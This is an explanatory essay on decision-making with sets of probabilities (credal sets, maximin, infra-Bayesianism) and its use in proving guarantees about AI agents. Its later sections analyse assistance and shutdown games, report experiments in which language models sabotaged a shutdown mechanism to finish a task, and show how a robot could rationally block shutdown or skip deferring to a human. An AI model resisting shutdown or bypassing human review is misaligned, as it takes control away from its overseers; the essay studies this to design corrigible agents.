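# Decision-making with sets of probabilities and guarantees about AI agents

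## What a guarantee about an agent says, and why use a set of probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard version gives the agent one probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A smaller tradition, imprecise probability, gives it a set of distributions and treats each as a possible description of the world. Some AI safety researchers have adopted this approach because they want to prove claims about agents in a world too complicated to describe exactly, and those claims need to hold even if the description is partly wrong. A claim that holds for every distribution in a set also holds for the true one, provided the set contains it.

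### The form of a guarantee

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward each morning, by the lift or by the ramp. The robot is the agent. Its environment is whatever produces its observations and rewards in response to its actions, which here means the lift, the building and the people in the corridor. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, say 10 if the lift works, 0 if it stalls, and 6 for the ramp, which is slow but never fails. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. Two examples are "always take the lift" and "take the lift until it first stalls, and the ramp from then on".

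If the lift stalls with probability $p$, a lift ride has an expected value of $10(1-p)$: each reward times its probability, summed. With $p = 0.01$ that comes to 9.9. Over many mornings the bookkeeping gets longer but no harder. Write $P$ for the environment, which supplies the probability of each observation $o$, and $\pi$ for the policy, which supplies the probability of each action $a$. Multiplying along a history gives the probability of that history,

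$$P^\pi(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_n,o_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,P(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A robot that tosses a fair coin to pick its route ends its first morning in a stalled lift with probability $0.5\times0.01=0.005$. Averaging the total reward $R$ over all histories with these weights gives $E_P^\pi[R]$, the expected value of the policy in that environment.

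Now let $C$ be a set of environments. A guarantee about the policy $\pi$ takes one of two forms:

$$E_P^\pi[R]\ \ge\ v\quad\text{for every }P\in C,$$

$$P^\pi(\text{violation})\ \le\ \delta\quad\text{for every }P\in C.$$

A specification is a formal statement of the behaviour that counts as safe, such as "the medicine arrives within the hour", and a "violation" is a failure to meet it. If the engineers know only that $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.5, and a stall always makes the medicine late, then "always take the lift" earns at least 5 a morning and violates the specification with probability at most 0.5. A single policy has to work for every $P$, which is much harder than choosing a policy after learning the true $P$.

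Such a claim depends on the set, the specification, and the proof or algorithm that connects them, and a fault in any of these can make it useless. Suppose the engineers took their range from records of well-maintained lifts, but this hospital's lift stalls on seven mornings in ten. The bound of 5 is correct for $C$, but the robot will average only 3. A specification that covers only arrival times also permits the robot to knock over a visitor on the way. Finally, a line of arithmetic is enough to prove the bound in the lift example, but an agent with millions of possible histories needs a long proof or a computer search, where a bug or a careless approximation can produce a bound that fails even inside $C$.

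### Credal sets and lower expectations

The engineers could have picked a value of $p$ from their range. If they don't, and the robot assigns no single probability to a stall, its uncertainty is Knightian. This differs from holding a probability with little confidence, since a gambler who says "one half, but I'm guessing" still has a number to calculate with.

A credal set represents Knightian uncertainty. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, the definition that de Cooman uses in his lecture slides on imprecision. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary ($p\le0.5$ rather than $p<0.5$). Convex means that if $P$ and $Q$ belong to the set, so does every mixture $\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a quantity $f$ that takes the value $f(\omega)$ in outcome $\omega$, each distribution gives an ordinary expected value $E_P(f)=\sum_\omega P(\omega)f(\omega)$.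 The lower and upper expectations are the extremes:

$$\underline{E}_C(f)=\min_{P\in C}E_P(f),\qquad \overline{E}_C(f)=\max_{P\in C}E_P(f).$$

For a lift ride they are 5 and 9.9. With the policy held fixed, a guarantee about reward means that the lower expectation of $R$ is at least $v$. A guarantee about safety means that the upper probability of a violation is at most $\delta$. The upper probability of an event is the upper expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The lower and upper expectations determine each other, since $\overline{E}_C(f)=-\underline{E}_C(-f)$.

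Closedness ensures that some member of the set attains the minimum. Adding mixtures to make the set convex doesn't change this minimum, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under the distributions being mixed. But mixing can destroy independence on which all the original distributions agree, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* counts as a puzzle. Suppose a coin with a chance of heads of either 0.2 or 0.8 is tossed twice, independently. An even mixture gives each toss a 0.5 chance of heads, but gives two heads a chance of $(0.04+0.64)/2=0.34$, where independence would require 0.25.

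Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary ones do. The standard illustration is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) works through. The urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 1 on blue has a lower expectation of 0, since there may be no blue marbles, and so does the same bet on yellow. But the bet on "blue or yellow" has a lower expectation of 2/3. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution can produce both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Ranking the bets by lower expectation does produce both, since red has 1/3 against 0 for blue, and "blue or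 yellow" has 2/3 against 1/3 for "red or yellow". How much this reveals about people is in dispute. Some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein have argued that subjects choose this way because they suspect someone has rigged the odds.

Another argument for sets starts from betting prices rather than intuitions about urns. The lower expectation of a gamble can be read as the highest price an agent will pay for it, and the upper expectation as the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. Bruno de Finetti, who derived the ordinary rules of probability from betting behaviour, assumed that the two prices are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out what follows if they may differ. Buying prices are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions exactly when they meet three conditions.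 The price of a gamble is never below its worst payout, the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and multiplying the stakes by any positive factor multiplies the price by the same factor.

### What an average hides

A Bayesian, who reasons with a single distribution, would put weights on the members of the set and average. Suppose the robot's designers give weight 0.9 to a good lift ($p=0.01$) and 0.1 to a bad one ($p=0.5$). The average chance of a stall is then $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.5=0.059$, so the lift is acceptable if the hospital tolerates late medicine with probability at most 0.1. This average is the right figure for an insurer who covers thousands of hospitals in those proportions, but in a hospital with the bad lift, half of all deliveries are late. The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.108,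 and the lift is no longer acceptable. Under the original weights, the lift's expected reward is 9.41, which is higher than the ramp's 6, but its lower expectation is only 5. The robot therefore takes the ramp under maximin, the rule that picks the option with the highest lower expectation.

The Bayesian can fairly answer that the robot will learn. After two stalls in two mornings, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the bad lift from 0.1 to more than 0.99. But this recovery needs realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Given realizability, the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the agent's predictions about what will happen under the policy it is following converge to the truth, though it may stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, statisticians call the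 prior misspecified, and the theorem no longer applies.

The damage can be slight or severe. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that believes it is watching independent tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $N$ tosses, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(N+2)$. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the agent settles on 1/2, which misses the pattern but is as good an approximation as its hypotheses allow. Suppose instead that the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven tosses the agent has seen five heads and gives the next one a probability of 2/3, just before eight tails in a row. After those eight, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before sixteen heads. It corrects itself more slowly each time and never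 arrives at a good approximation.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks no collection of hypotheses can be rich enough to prevent this. She and Alexander Appel created infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which each hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she argued that an agent can compute only with hypotheses simpler than itself, so a Bayesian agent starts out with a false certainty that the world is computationally simple. Some guarantees survive if the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she considers that unrealistic too.

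A commenter on Gelb's post questioned whether a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses. For example, a network might be labelled by the size of its largest group of mutually connected points, or by the size of its largest group of mutually unconnected points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell the two rules apart with one query, by submitting a network of $n$ points with every pair connected and checking whether the label is $n$ or 1. Someone replied in the same thread that the example was valid but contrived, and that outside such cases, a class of hypotheses that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn will hardly ever contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the wider world, but much less of a concern for one that plays chess.

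Using sets of probabilities relaxes the realizability requirement. In an example Kosoy gave on AXRP, the world is an endless string of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution under which the even bits are zero, and the odd bits can follow any law, even an uncomputable one. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why one should not simply average over that set. She answered that the average is again a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits, about which the agent knows nothing. Part of the realizability requirement remains, because the truth must still lie inside one of the sets. Widening a set can also weaken the guarantee. The set of all distributions is sure to contain the truth, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

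### Betting against a predictor

Gelb's post also describes a game in which an agent loses money by using a single probability distribution. The game has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who knows the answers and can foresee how the agent will bet, chooses which question to ask. The agent bets yes, bets no, or declines to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

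Bob is a Bayesian. He has one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and it stays the same however he bets. Whatever that distribution is, once he hears the question either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least one half, so the likelier answer looks worth at least $0.5\times1.1-0.5\times1=0.05$ dollars. Bob therefore always bets. He would be right on both questions with probability 1/4, and in the remaining cases Omega asks him one that he gets wrong. His real expected payoff is

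$$\tfrac14\times1.1-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475.$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, the traditional name for a series of bets that each look acceptable and together guarantee a loss. (Strictly, Bob wins a quarter of the rounds. The loss is certain only as a long-run average.)

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains all the joint distributions Bob might have adopted. Suppose she plans to answer yes to both questions. In one member of her set, Omega asks B when only A's correct answer is yes, and asks A otherwise. Under that distribution she wins only when both correct answers are yes, and her expected payoff is −0.475. For every other plan that bets on both questions, some member of the set gives the same expected payoff. Declining pays 0 under every member, so she declines.

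Two details limit what this example shows. If Ingrid could bet by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, she would be right half the time whichever question came up, and would earn 0.05 dollars a round under every distribution in her set. Declining is therefore best only if Omega can predict her coin too. Bob would also decline if he adopted the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on how he is going to bet. Gelb objects that this gives Bob an odd causal picture of the world, but the hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and a Bayesian who had it would do fine in this game. The case for sets of probabilities is stronger where the other party is too complex for the agent to model.

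### Where the idea came from

Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, traces the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Ellsberg's urn made the distinction testable forty years later. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that evidence sometimes warrants no determinate probability, and he represented such states of belief by convex sets of probabilities, which he called credal sets. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which an agent's preferences amount to ranking options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, developed the approach into a full theory of statistics and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,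 did much to give the field its name. Kosoy and Appel began to publish infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Kosoy told AXRP that their main novelty was to connect imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. They also generalised the credal set to the infradistribution, a set of what they call a-measures, each of which pairs a scaled distribution with a constant. They needed this generalisation because an agent that updates each distribution in a credal set separately can end up acting against its own earlier plan.

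## Rules for choosing when probabilities form a set

The hospital robot took the ramp because it followed maximin. A robot with the same credal set but a different rule could take the lift. With a single distribution, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A set of distributions gives each option a range of expected values, and when the ranges overlap, there is more than one reasonable way to compare them.

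### Six rules and a faulty machine

Suppose an agent has to run a machine that may be faulty, and the maintenance records support only the claim that the probability $p$ of a fault lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent can proceed at full power, proceed partly, go slowly, or ask a human to take over. An option $d$ that pays $s_d$ if the machine is sound and $f_d$ if it is faulty has the expected value

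$$E_p(d)=(1-p)\,s_d+p\,f_d .$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its highest and lowest values lie at the two ends of the interval.

| Option | Sound | Faulty | Expected value at $p=0.1$ | Expected value at $p=0.5$ | Largest regret against the best option for the true $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Proceed partly | 60 | −10 | 53 | 25 | 27 |
| Go slowly | 36 | 18 | 34.2 | 27 | 45.8 |
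| Ask a human | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

Under maximin, the agent picks the option that attains

$$\max_d\ \underline{E}(d),\qquad \underline{E}(d)=\min_{0.1\le p\le 0.5}E_p(d).$$

The lower expectations are 0, 25, 27 and 30, so the agent asks the human. Its expected reward is then at least 30 for every $p$ in the interval, and no other option guarantees an expected reward that high.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also gives credit for the best case. The designer chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises

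$$\alpha\,\underline{E}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{E}(d).$$

With $\alpha=1/2$ the four scores are 40, 39, 30.6 and 30, and the agent proceeds. It proceeds only partly when $\alpha$ is between about 0.52 and 0.82, and asks when $\alpha$ is higher. Inspecting the machine cannot settle what $\alpha$ should be, because $\alpha$ describes the designer's attitude. The score of 40 is not a guarantee, since proceeding has a lower expectation of 0.

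Minimax regret compares each option with a benchmark, which here is whichever of the four options would be best if the agent knew $p$. The agent picks the option that attains

$$\min_d\ \max_{p}\ \Big[\max_{e}E_p(e)-E_p(d)\Big].$$

At $p=0.1$ the benchmark is to proceed, which yields 80, and at $p=0.5$ it is to ask, which yields 30. Proceeding partly falls short of these by 27 and 5. Its largest regret is therefore 27, which is lower than the largest regret of any other option in the table, so the agent proceeds partly and never expects to lose more than 27 compared with someone who knew $p$. A more demanding benchmark is someone who knew whether this particular machine was faulty. The largest expected regrets are then 65, 40, 58.8 and 63, and the agent still proceeds partly.

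Regret is awkward because its benchmark depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent could also overload the machine, for 130 if it is sound and −200 if it is faulty. At $p=0.1$ overloading is worth 97, which raises the largest regret of proceeding partly to 44, while that of proceeding at full power stays at 30. The agent therefore switches from proceeding partly to proceeding at full power, even though it rejects overloading, which has a largest regret of 65. Under maximin, the ranking of two options never depends on a third.

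The remaining rules eliminate options and may leave several. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with maximin, after removing any option that another option matches or beats in every state of the world. That step removes nothing in the machine example, because the options that pay more on a sound machine pay less on a faulty one.

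Interval dominance strikes out $d$ if some other option $e$ satisfies

$$\underline{E}(e)>\overline{E}(d).$$

A discarded option $d$ does worse than $e$ even when $d$ is evaluated at the $p$ most favourable to it and $e$ at the $p$ least favourable to it. The highest lower expectation in the table is 30, and no option has an upper expectation below 30, so all four survive.

Maximality compares the options at the same $p$. It strikes out $d$ if some $e$ satisfies

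$$\underline{E}(e-d)>0,$$

which means that $e$ has the higher expected value at every $p$ in the set. The survivors are options that no single rival always beats. All four survive this test too, since for each pair of options the better one at $p=0.1$ is the worse one at $p=0.5$. A coin example that Troffaes works through brings out the difference between the two rules. The chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their ranges, 1.12 to 2.8 and about 0.93 to 2.78, overlap almost entirely, so interval dominance keeps both. But at any given chance of heads within the range, the bet that cannot lose money is better by at least 0.02, and maximality discards its rival.

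E-admissibility keeps $d$ only if $d$ is best under at least one distribution in the set:

$$E_p(d)\ge E_p(e)\ \text{ for every } e,\ \text{ for some } p \text{ in the set}.$$

Proceeding is best for $p$ up to $4/13$ (about 0.31), proceeding partly from there to $3/7$ (about 0.43), and asking above that. Going slowly is never best, so this rule discards it and no other option. Maximality kept it because no single option beats it at every value of $p$. If the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between proceeding partly and asking, its expected value is 41.5 at $p=0.1$ and 27.5 at $p=0.5$, against 34.2 and 27 for going slowly. The coin toss is also better at every value in between, so maximality discards going slowly too if coin tosses are allowed. Troffaes shows that the two rules agree whenever the agent may use every random mixture of its options.

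He also proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, that every maximal option survives interval dominance, and that a maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In the coin example, maximin selects a sure payment of 2.35, although for each possible chance of heads some other bet has a higher expected payoff. One of those bets pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. An agent that takes the first with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5 has an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands. So whether an agent can randomise affects the guarantee it can give, as it did in Ingrid's game against Omega.

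The amount of computation also matters when there are many options. With $n$ options, interval dominance needs $2n$ lower and upper expectations, while maximality needs $n^2-n$ lower expectations, one for each ordered pair. For the four options in the machine example, that is 8 versus 12, but for a thousand options it is 2,000 versus 999,000. The stricter rules discard every option that interval dominance discards, so Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance first to shorten the list.

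### The theorem behind maximin

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives maximin from conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent chooses among acts, and an act $f$ assigns to each state of the world a lottery over prizes. Write $f\succeq g$ when the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. The mixture $\alpha f+(1-\alpha)g$ is the act that gives, in each state, the lottery from $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and the lottery from $g$ otherwise.

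The theorem has six conditions. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. They are continuous, meaning that they do not jump when the probabilities in a mixture change slightly. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The other two conditions are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Preferences meet all six exactly when there is a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions and a utility function $u$ such that

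$$f\succeq g\iff \min_{P\in C}E_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}E_P[u(g)].$$

The preferences also fix the set $C$ uniquely.

Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either. Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might accept this axiom. The bets on blue and on yellow are equally attractive, each with a lower expectation of 0. If a fair coin decides which colour the agent bets on, the agent's chance of winning is 1/3 however the sixty marbles divide between the two colours, so the mixture is a hedge against the unknown proportion. A Bayesian gains nothing from this hedge, since a mixture of two acts with equal expected value has the same expected value. An agent that follows the Hurwicz rule and puts more weight on the best case than on the worst violates the axiom, because it values each separate bet at more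 than 1/3 and so would refuse the hedge.

Certainty-independence weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The standard axiom requires that if $f$ is preferred to $g$, then mixing both with any third act $h$ in the same proportion preserves the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. The urn shows why the restriction is needed. An agent that follows maximin prefers a bet on red, with lower expectation 1/3, to a bet on blue, with lower expectation 0. If each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the lower expectation becomes 1/6 for red with yellow and 1/3 for blue with yellow. The preference reverses because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on blue but not the bet on red. A constant act provides no hedge, so mixing with one cannot reverse a preference.

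Someone who finds the hedge attractive and accepts the other conditions is therefore committed to maximin over some set. But the set is derived from the agent's own preferences, and none of the axioms connects it to evidence. An agent could satisfy all six axioms while its $C$ leaves out the true distribution, in which case its lower expectations guarantee nothing about the actual world.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

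The most common complaint about maximin is that it ignores how well an option does under the more favorable probabilities in the set. If $p$ is really 0.1, the agent that asks expects 30 when it could have expected 80 by proceeding. If the payoffs of proceeding were ten thousand times as large, the agent would stand to gain or lose a million, and the expected value of proceeding would range from 0 to 800,000. Its lower expectation would still be 0, so the agent would still ask.

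The rule uses the worst distribution in the set, not the worst outcome, and part of the complaint comes from confusing the two. An agent that looked only at outcomes would act as if the machine were certain to fail, whereas this agent acts as if $p$ were 0.5. If better records brought the upper limit down to 0.2, the lower expectation of proceeding would rise to 60 and the agent would proceed. It proceeds whenever the upper limit is below about 0.31, proceeds partly between 0.31 and 0.43, and asks above that. Its caution depends on the width of the set, which evidence can narrow. The rule ranks the options by their worst payoffs only in complete ignorance, when $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

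Troffaes describes maximin as the best play in a game against a nature that picks the distribution to hurt the agent. A designer can have reason to use maximin without believing in a hostile nature, because by definition it gives the highest guarantee that holds for every distribution in the set. That makes it a natural rule for an agent whose failures nobody could repair. It suits an operator with thousands of cheap machines much less well, because the operator cares about the total, and good results on some machines can offset a poor result on another. Minimax regret looks better for such an operator, although it gives up 5 points of guaranteed reward in the example.

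The reward that a cautious rule can guarantee also depends on the options available. If the agent couldn't ask, maximin would have it go slowly, and its guaranteed expected reward would fall from 30 to 27. An agent that asks whenever its set of probabilities is wide hands much of its work back to people, and the reward of 30 for asking has to account for that work.

### Rules that leave several options open

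Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility avoid pessimism by discarding fewer options. Troffaes points out that when the credal set shrinks, these rules may eliminate more options but never restore one they had eliminated. Maximin lacks this property. If $p$ turns out to lie between 0.1 and 0.2, for example, all three rules leave only proceeding. Maximin also selects proceeding, which it had previously rejected in favor of asking.

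These permissive rules often don't determine what the agent will do. This is a serious problem for guarantees, which must cover the worst option a rule permits. If we know only that the agent picks some E-admissible option, it may proceed at full power, and the highest expected reward we can guarantee is 0, compared with 30 for an agent known to follow maximin.

Bradley accepts the indecision and argues that it is not a defect. Engineers have to design flood defences without knowing the future distribution of floods, and he thinks that in such cases rationality may only rule out some options. Anyone who picked an optimum from weak evidence would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. This is a good account of what a person can be blamed for, because nobody calls it irrational to rule out the bad options and then choose among the rest on some other ground. But a deployed agent needs that other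 ground specified in advance, or its behaviour will depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which a program lists the options.

The designer can combine rules, for example by having the agent apply E-admissibility and then maximin to the options that remain. In the machine example, this agent will ask, with the full guarantee of 30. In the coin example, if it cannot randomise, it rejects the sure 2.35 and takes a bet whose lower expectation is 2.28. Alternatively, the designer can let the agent hand over to a human whenever it cannot decide. Whether the agent will do so depends on how it values the human's judgement, and the figure of 30 for asking assumed that value.

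### When a robot should defer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse that question with an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what it is. The model builds on an earlier off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The human first reports some preferences between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to learn a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. The robot then has a proposal $x$. It can carry out $x$ at once, keep the status quo $o$, or defer to the human. If it defers, she either lets the proposal go ahead or switches the robot off, which leaves her with $o$. She is rational if she always picks the option with the higher utility. Otherwise she is boundedly rational, and random noise sometimes makes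 her pick the worse option, more often when the two utilities are close.

A small example shows why their results hold. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and the robot thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a rational human is worth 5, because she would accept the proposal in the good case and stop it in the bad case. If the human errs one time in five, deferring is worth $0.5\times0.8\times10-0.5\times0.2\times6=3.4$, still better than acting. If she errs two times in five, it is worth only 1.8, and the robot acts without her. If the robot is instead certain that the proposal is worth 10, acting is worth 10, while deferring to a human who errs one time in five is worth 8.

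Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. With a rational human, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot, because

$$E[\max(\nu(x),\nu(o))]\ \ge\ \max(E[\nu(x)],E[\nu(o)]),$$

where $\nu$ is her utility. If the robot has no uncertainty, deferring to a rational human ties with the better of the other two moves. With a boundedly rational human, a robot without uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain one defers if what it can learn from her choice outweighs her mistakes. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible person, though it may not be enough. If messages cost the human something, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a rational human.

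They also simulated the game 1,000 times, each time giving the robot 30 noisy preferences to learn from. When the robot kept only its best estimate of the utility function, it never deferred. When it used any of three approximations to the full distribution, it deferred in some runs, and the differences between the three were small.

These theorems hold in a model with favorable assumptions. The robot's only goal is the human's good, and it knows how noisy her choices are. Its prior is the distribution from which the game draws her utility, so realizability holds by construction. The robot has a single distribution over her utilities, so its uncertainty is not Knightian. Benavoli and colleagues reply to critics who want sets of probabilities here that a robot can learn by ordinary Bayesian methods that a human has imprecise preferences. That is correct, but it doesn't help a robot whose prior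 leaves out the truth. Benavoli and colleagues also report a finding by Garber and colleagues that the guarantees can fail if the robot and human hold different beliefs about the state of the world.

### Humans with options they cannot compare

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem assumes this, and so does the game described so far. But a person may care about both speed and safety without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Benavoli and colleagues represent her preferences with several utility functions. An option is then acceptable to her if no other option is better under all of them. A stricter test requires the option to be best under at least one. These tests correspond to maximality and E-admissibility respectively, with utility functions in place of probability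 distributions.

Developers often train language models on human judgements in which an annotator has to say which of two answers is better, with no way to reply that they are incomparable. Suppose she resolves each conflict by weighting her two utilities with $w$ and $1-w$, where $w$ varies a little from one occasion to the next around an average $\bar w$. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which $x$ exceeds $y$ under each utility. The probability that she picks $x$ is then approximately

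$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar w\,\Delta_1+(1-\bar w)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies. With $\Delta_1=4$, $\Delta_2=-3$, $\bar w=1/2$ and $\tau=0.1$, she picks $x$ about 76% of the time and $y$ otherwise. If both utilities favour $x$, say by 4 and by 3, she picks it practically every time.

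The reversals look like noise to the robot. The formula has the same structure as the one for a boundedly rational human, except that the noise grows when the human's utilities conflict. So a person who is fully rational by her own standards looks error-prone, and a robot without uncertainty will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start". The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because a robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may defer to a human who looks noisy. The formula does give developers a good reason to let annotators answer "I can't compare these", which would take little effort.

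When the human may report incomparability, the game has a separate payoff for each utility. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other move then dominates deferring to a rational human, and they regard this as a recovery of the earlier result. For an uncertain robot, the new result is weaker, because the earlier one showed that deferring was optimal. Other moves may now be equally permissible, so the indecision objection applies again. They answer it by assuming that an undecided robot takes no action.

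Their companion claim is that a robot without uncertainty always finds deferring to a boundedly rational human dominated. This holds if an option has to be best under one of the utilities to survive, but it fails on the more permissive test whenever $x$ and $o$ are incomparable. For example, suppose $x$ is worth $(1,0)$ under the two utilities and $o$ is worth $(0,1)$. A human who picks each half the time yields $(0.5,0.5)$, and neither $x$ nor $o$ is better than that under both utilities.

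### Putting shutdown first

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its work well. As motivation, Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The shutdown game of Benavoli and colleagues extends the assistance game so that each of the robot's options combines a task with a choice between staying on and shutting down, and the human's message includes an instruction about which she wants.

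If the value of the task and the value of shutting down are independent, total utility is the sum of the two. A fixed value for shutting down cannot make the robot always comply with both "shut down" and "stay on", because the first requires shutting down to be worth more than staying on by a margin no task could offset, and the second requires the reverse. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the value has to depend on the instruction, for example through a bonus for following it. Such a bonus is hard to learn from examples. If the training data omit the instruction, the robot learns whichever choice most examples favour and then resists the opposite instruction. They therefore suggest building the bonus in and learning only the value of the tasks.

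The size of the bonus is also a problem. If it is 100 and each task is worth 30, a robot that can finish four more tasks by blocking a shutdown gains 120, more than the bonus, so it blocks the shutdown. If the number of tasks has no limit, enough extra tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus makes all compliant options equally and infinitely valuable, so the robot can no longer rank good work above bad.

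A lexicographic utility solves this by ranking options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the value of the tasks only to break ties. No number of completed tasks can then make up for one act of disobedience. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others. The paper's results show that a finite bonus has the same effect as long as the total value of the tasks has a known limit, although its title presents non-Archimedean preferences as a requirement.

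Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive for coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown instruction safer to rank first, since its meaning is clear and its consequences are manageable, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. In their model, the robot also controls with certainty whether it complies. A robot that could only influence the probability of a successful shutdown would give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by a millionth. The paper leaves the implementation of a lexicographic utility in an actual system to future work.

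## Where the set of probabilities comes from

Every rule in the machine example assumes that the probability of a fault is between 0.1 and 0.5. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails. Engineers can get such a range by counting past faults, allowing a margin around a best guess, asking someone who knows the machine, or comparing records from several sites.

### Counting past cases

Suppose inspectors found $k$ faults in $n$ inspections, which gives an estimated frequency of $\hat p=k/n$. Other values of $p$ could have produced the same records. The relative likelihood of a value $p$ is the probability of the records under $p$ divided by their probability under $\hat p$. It equals 1 at $\hat p$ and falls towards 0 as $p$ moves away. The engineers can keep every $p$ whose relative likelihood is at least some threshold $\alpha$. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine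 Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write such a set in a form that, for a single unknown probability, becomes

$$\Big\{p:\ \hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}\Big\}.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p$ lies from $\hat p$. The allowed divergence shrinks as $n$ grows. A threshold of about 0.15 gives an approximate 95% confidence interval when $n$ is large, by a theorem Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. With 4 faults in 15 inspections, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.52, close to the range in the machine example. With 40 faults in 150, it runs from 0.20 to 0.34. An agent that follows maximin asks a human in the first case and proceeds partly in the second, and its guaranteed expected reward rises from 30 to about 36.

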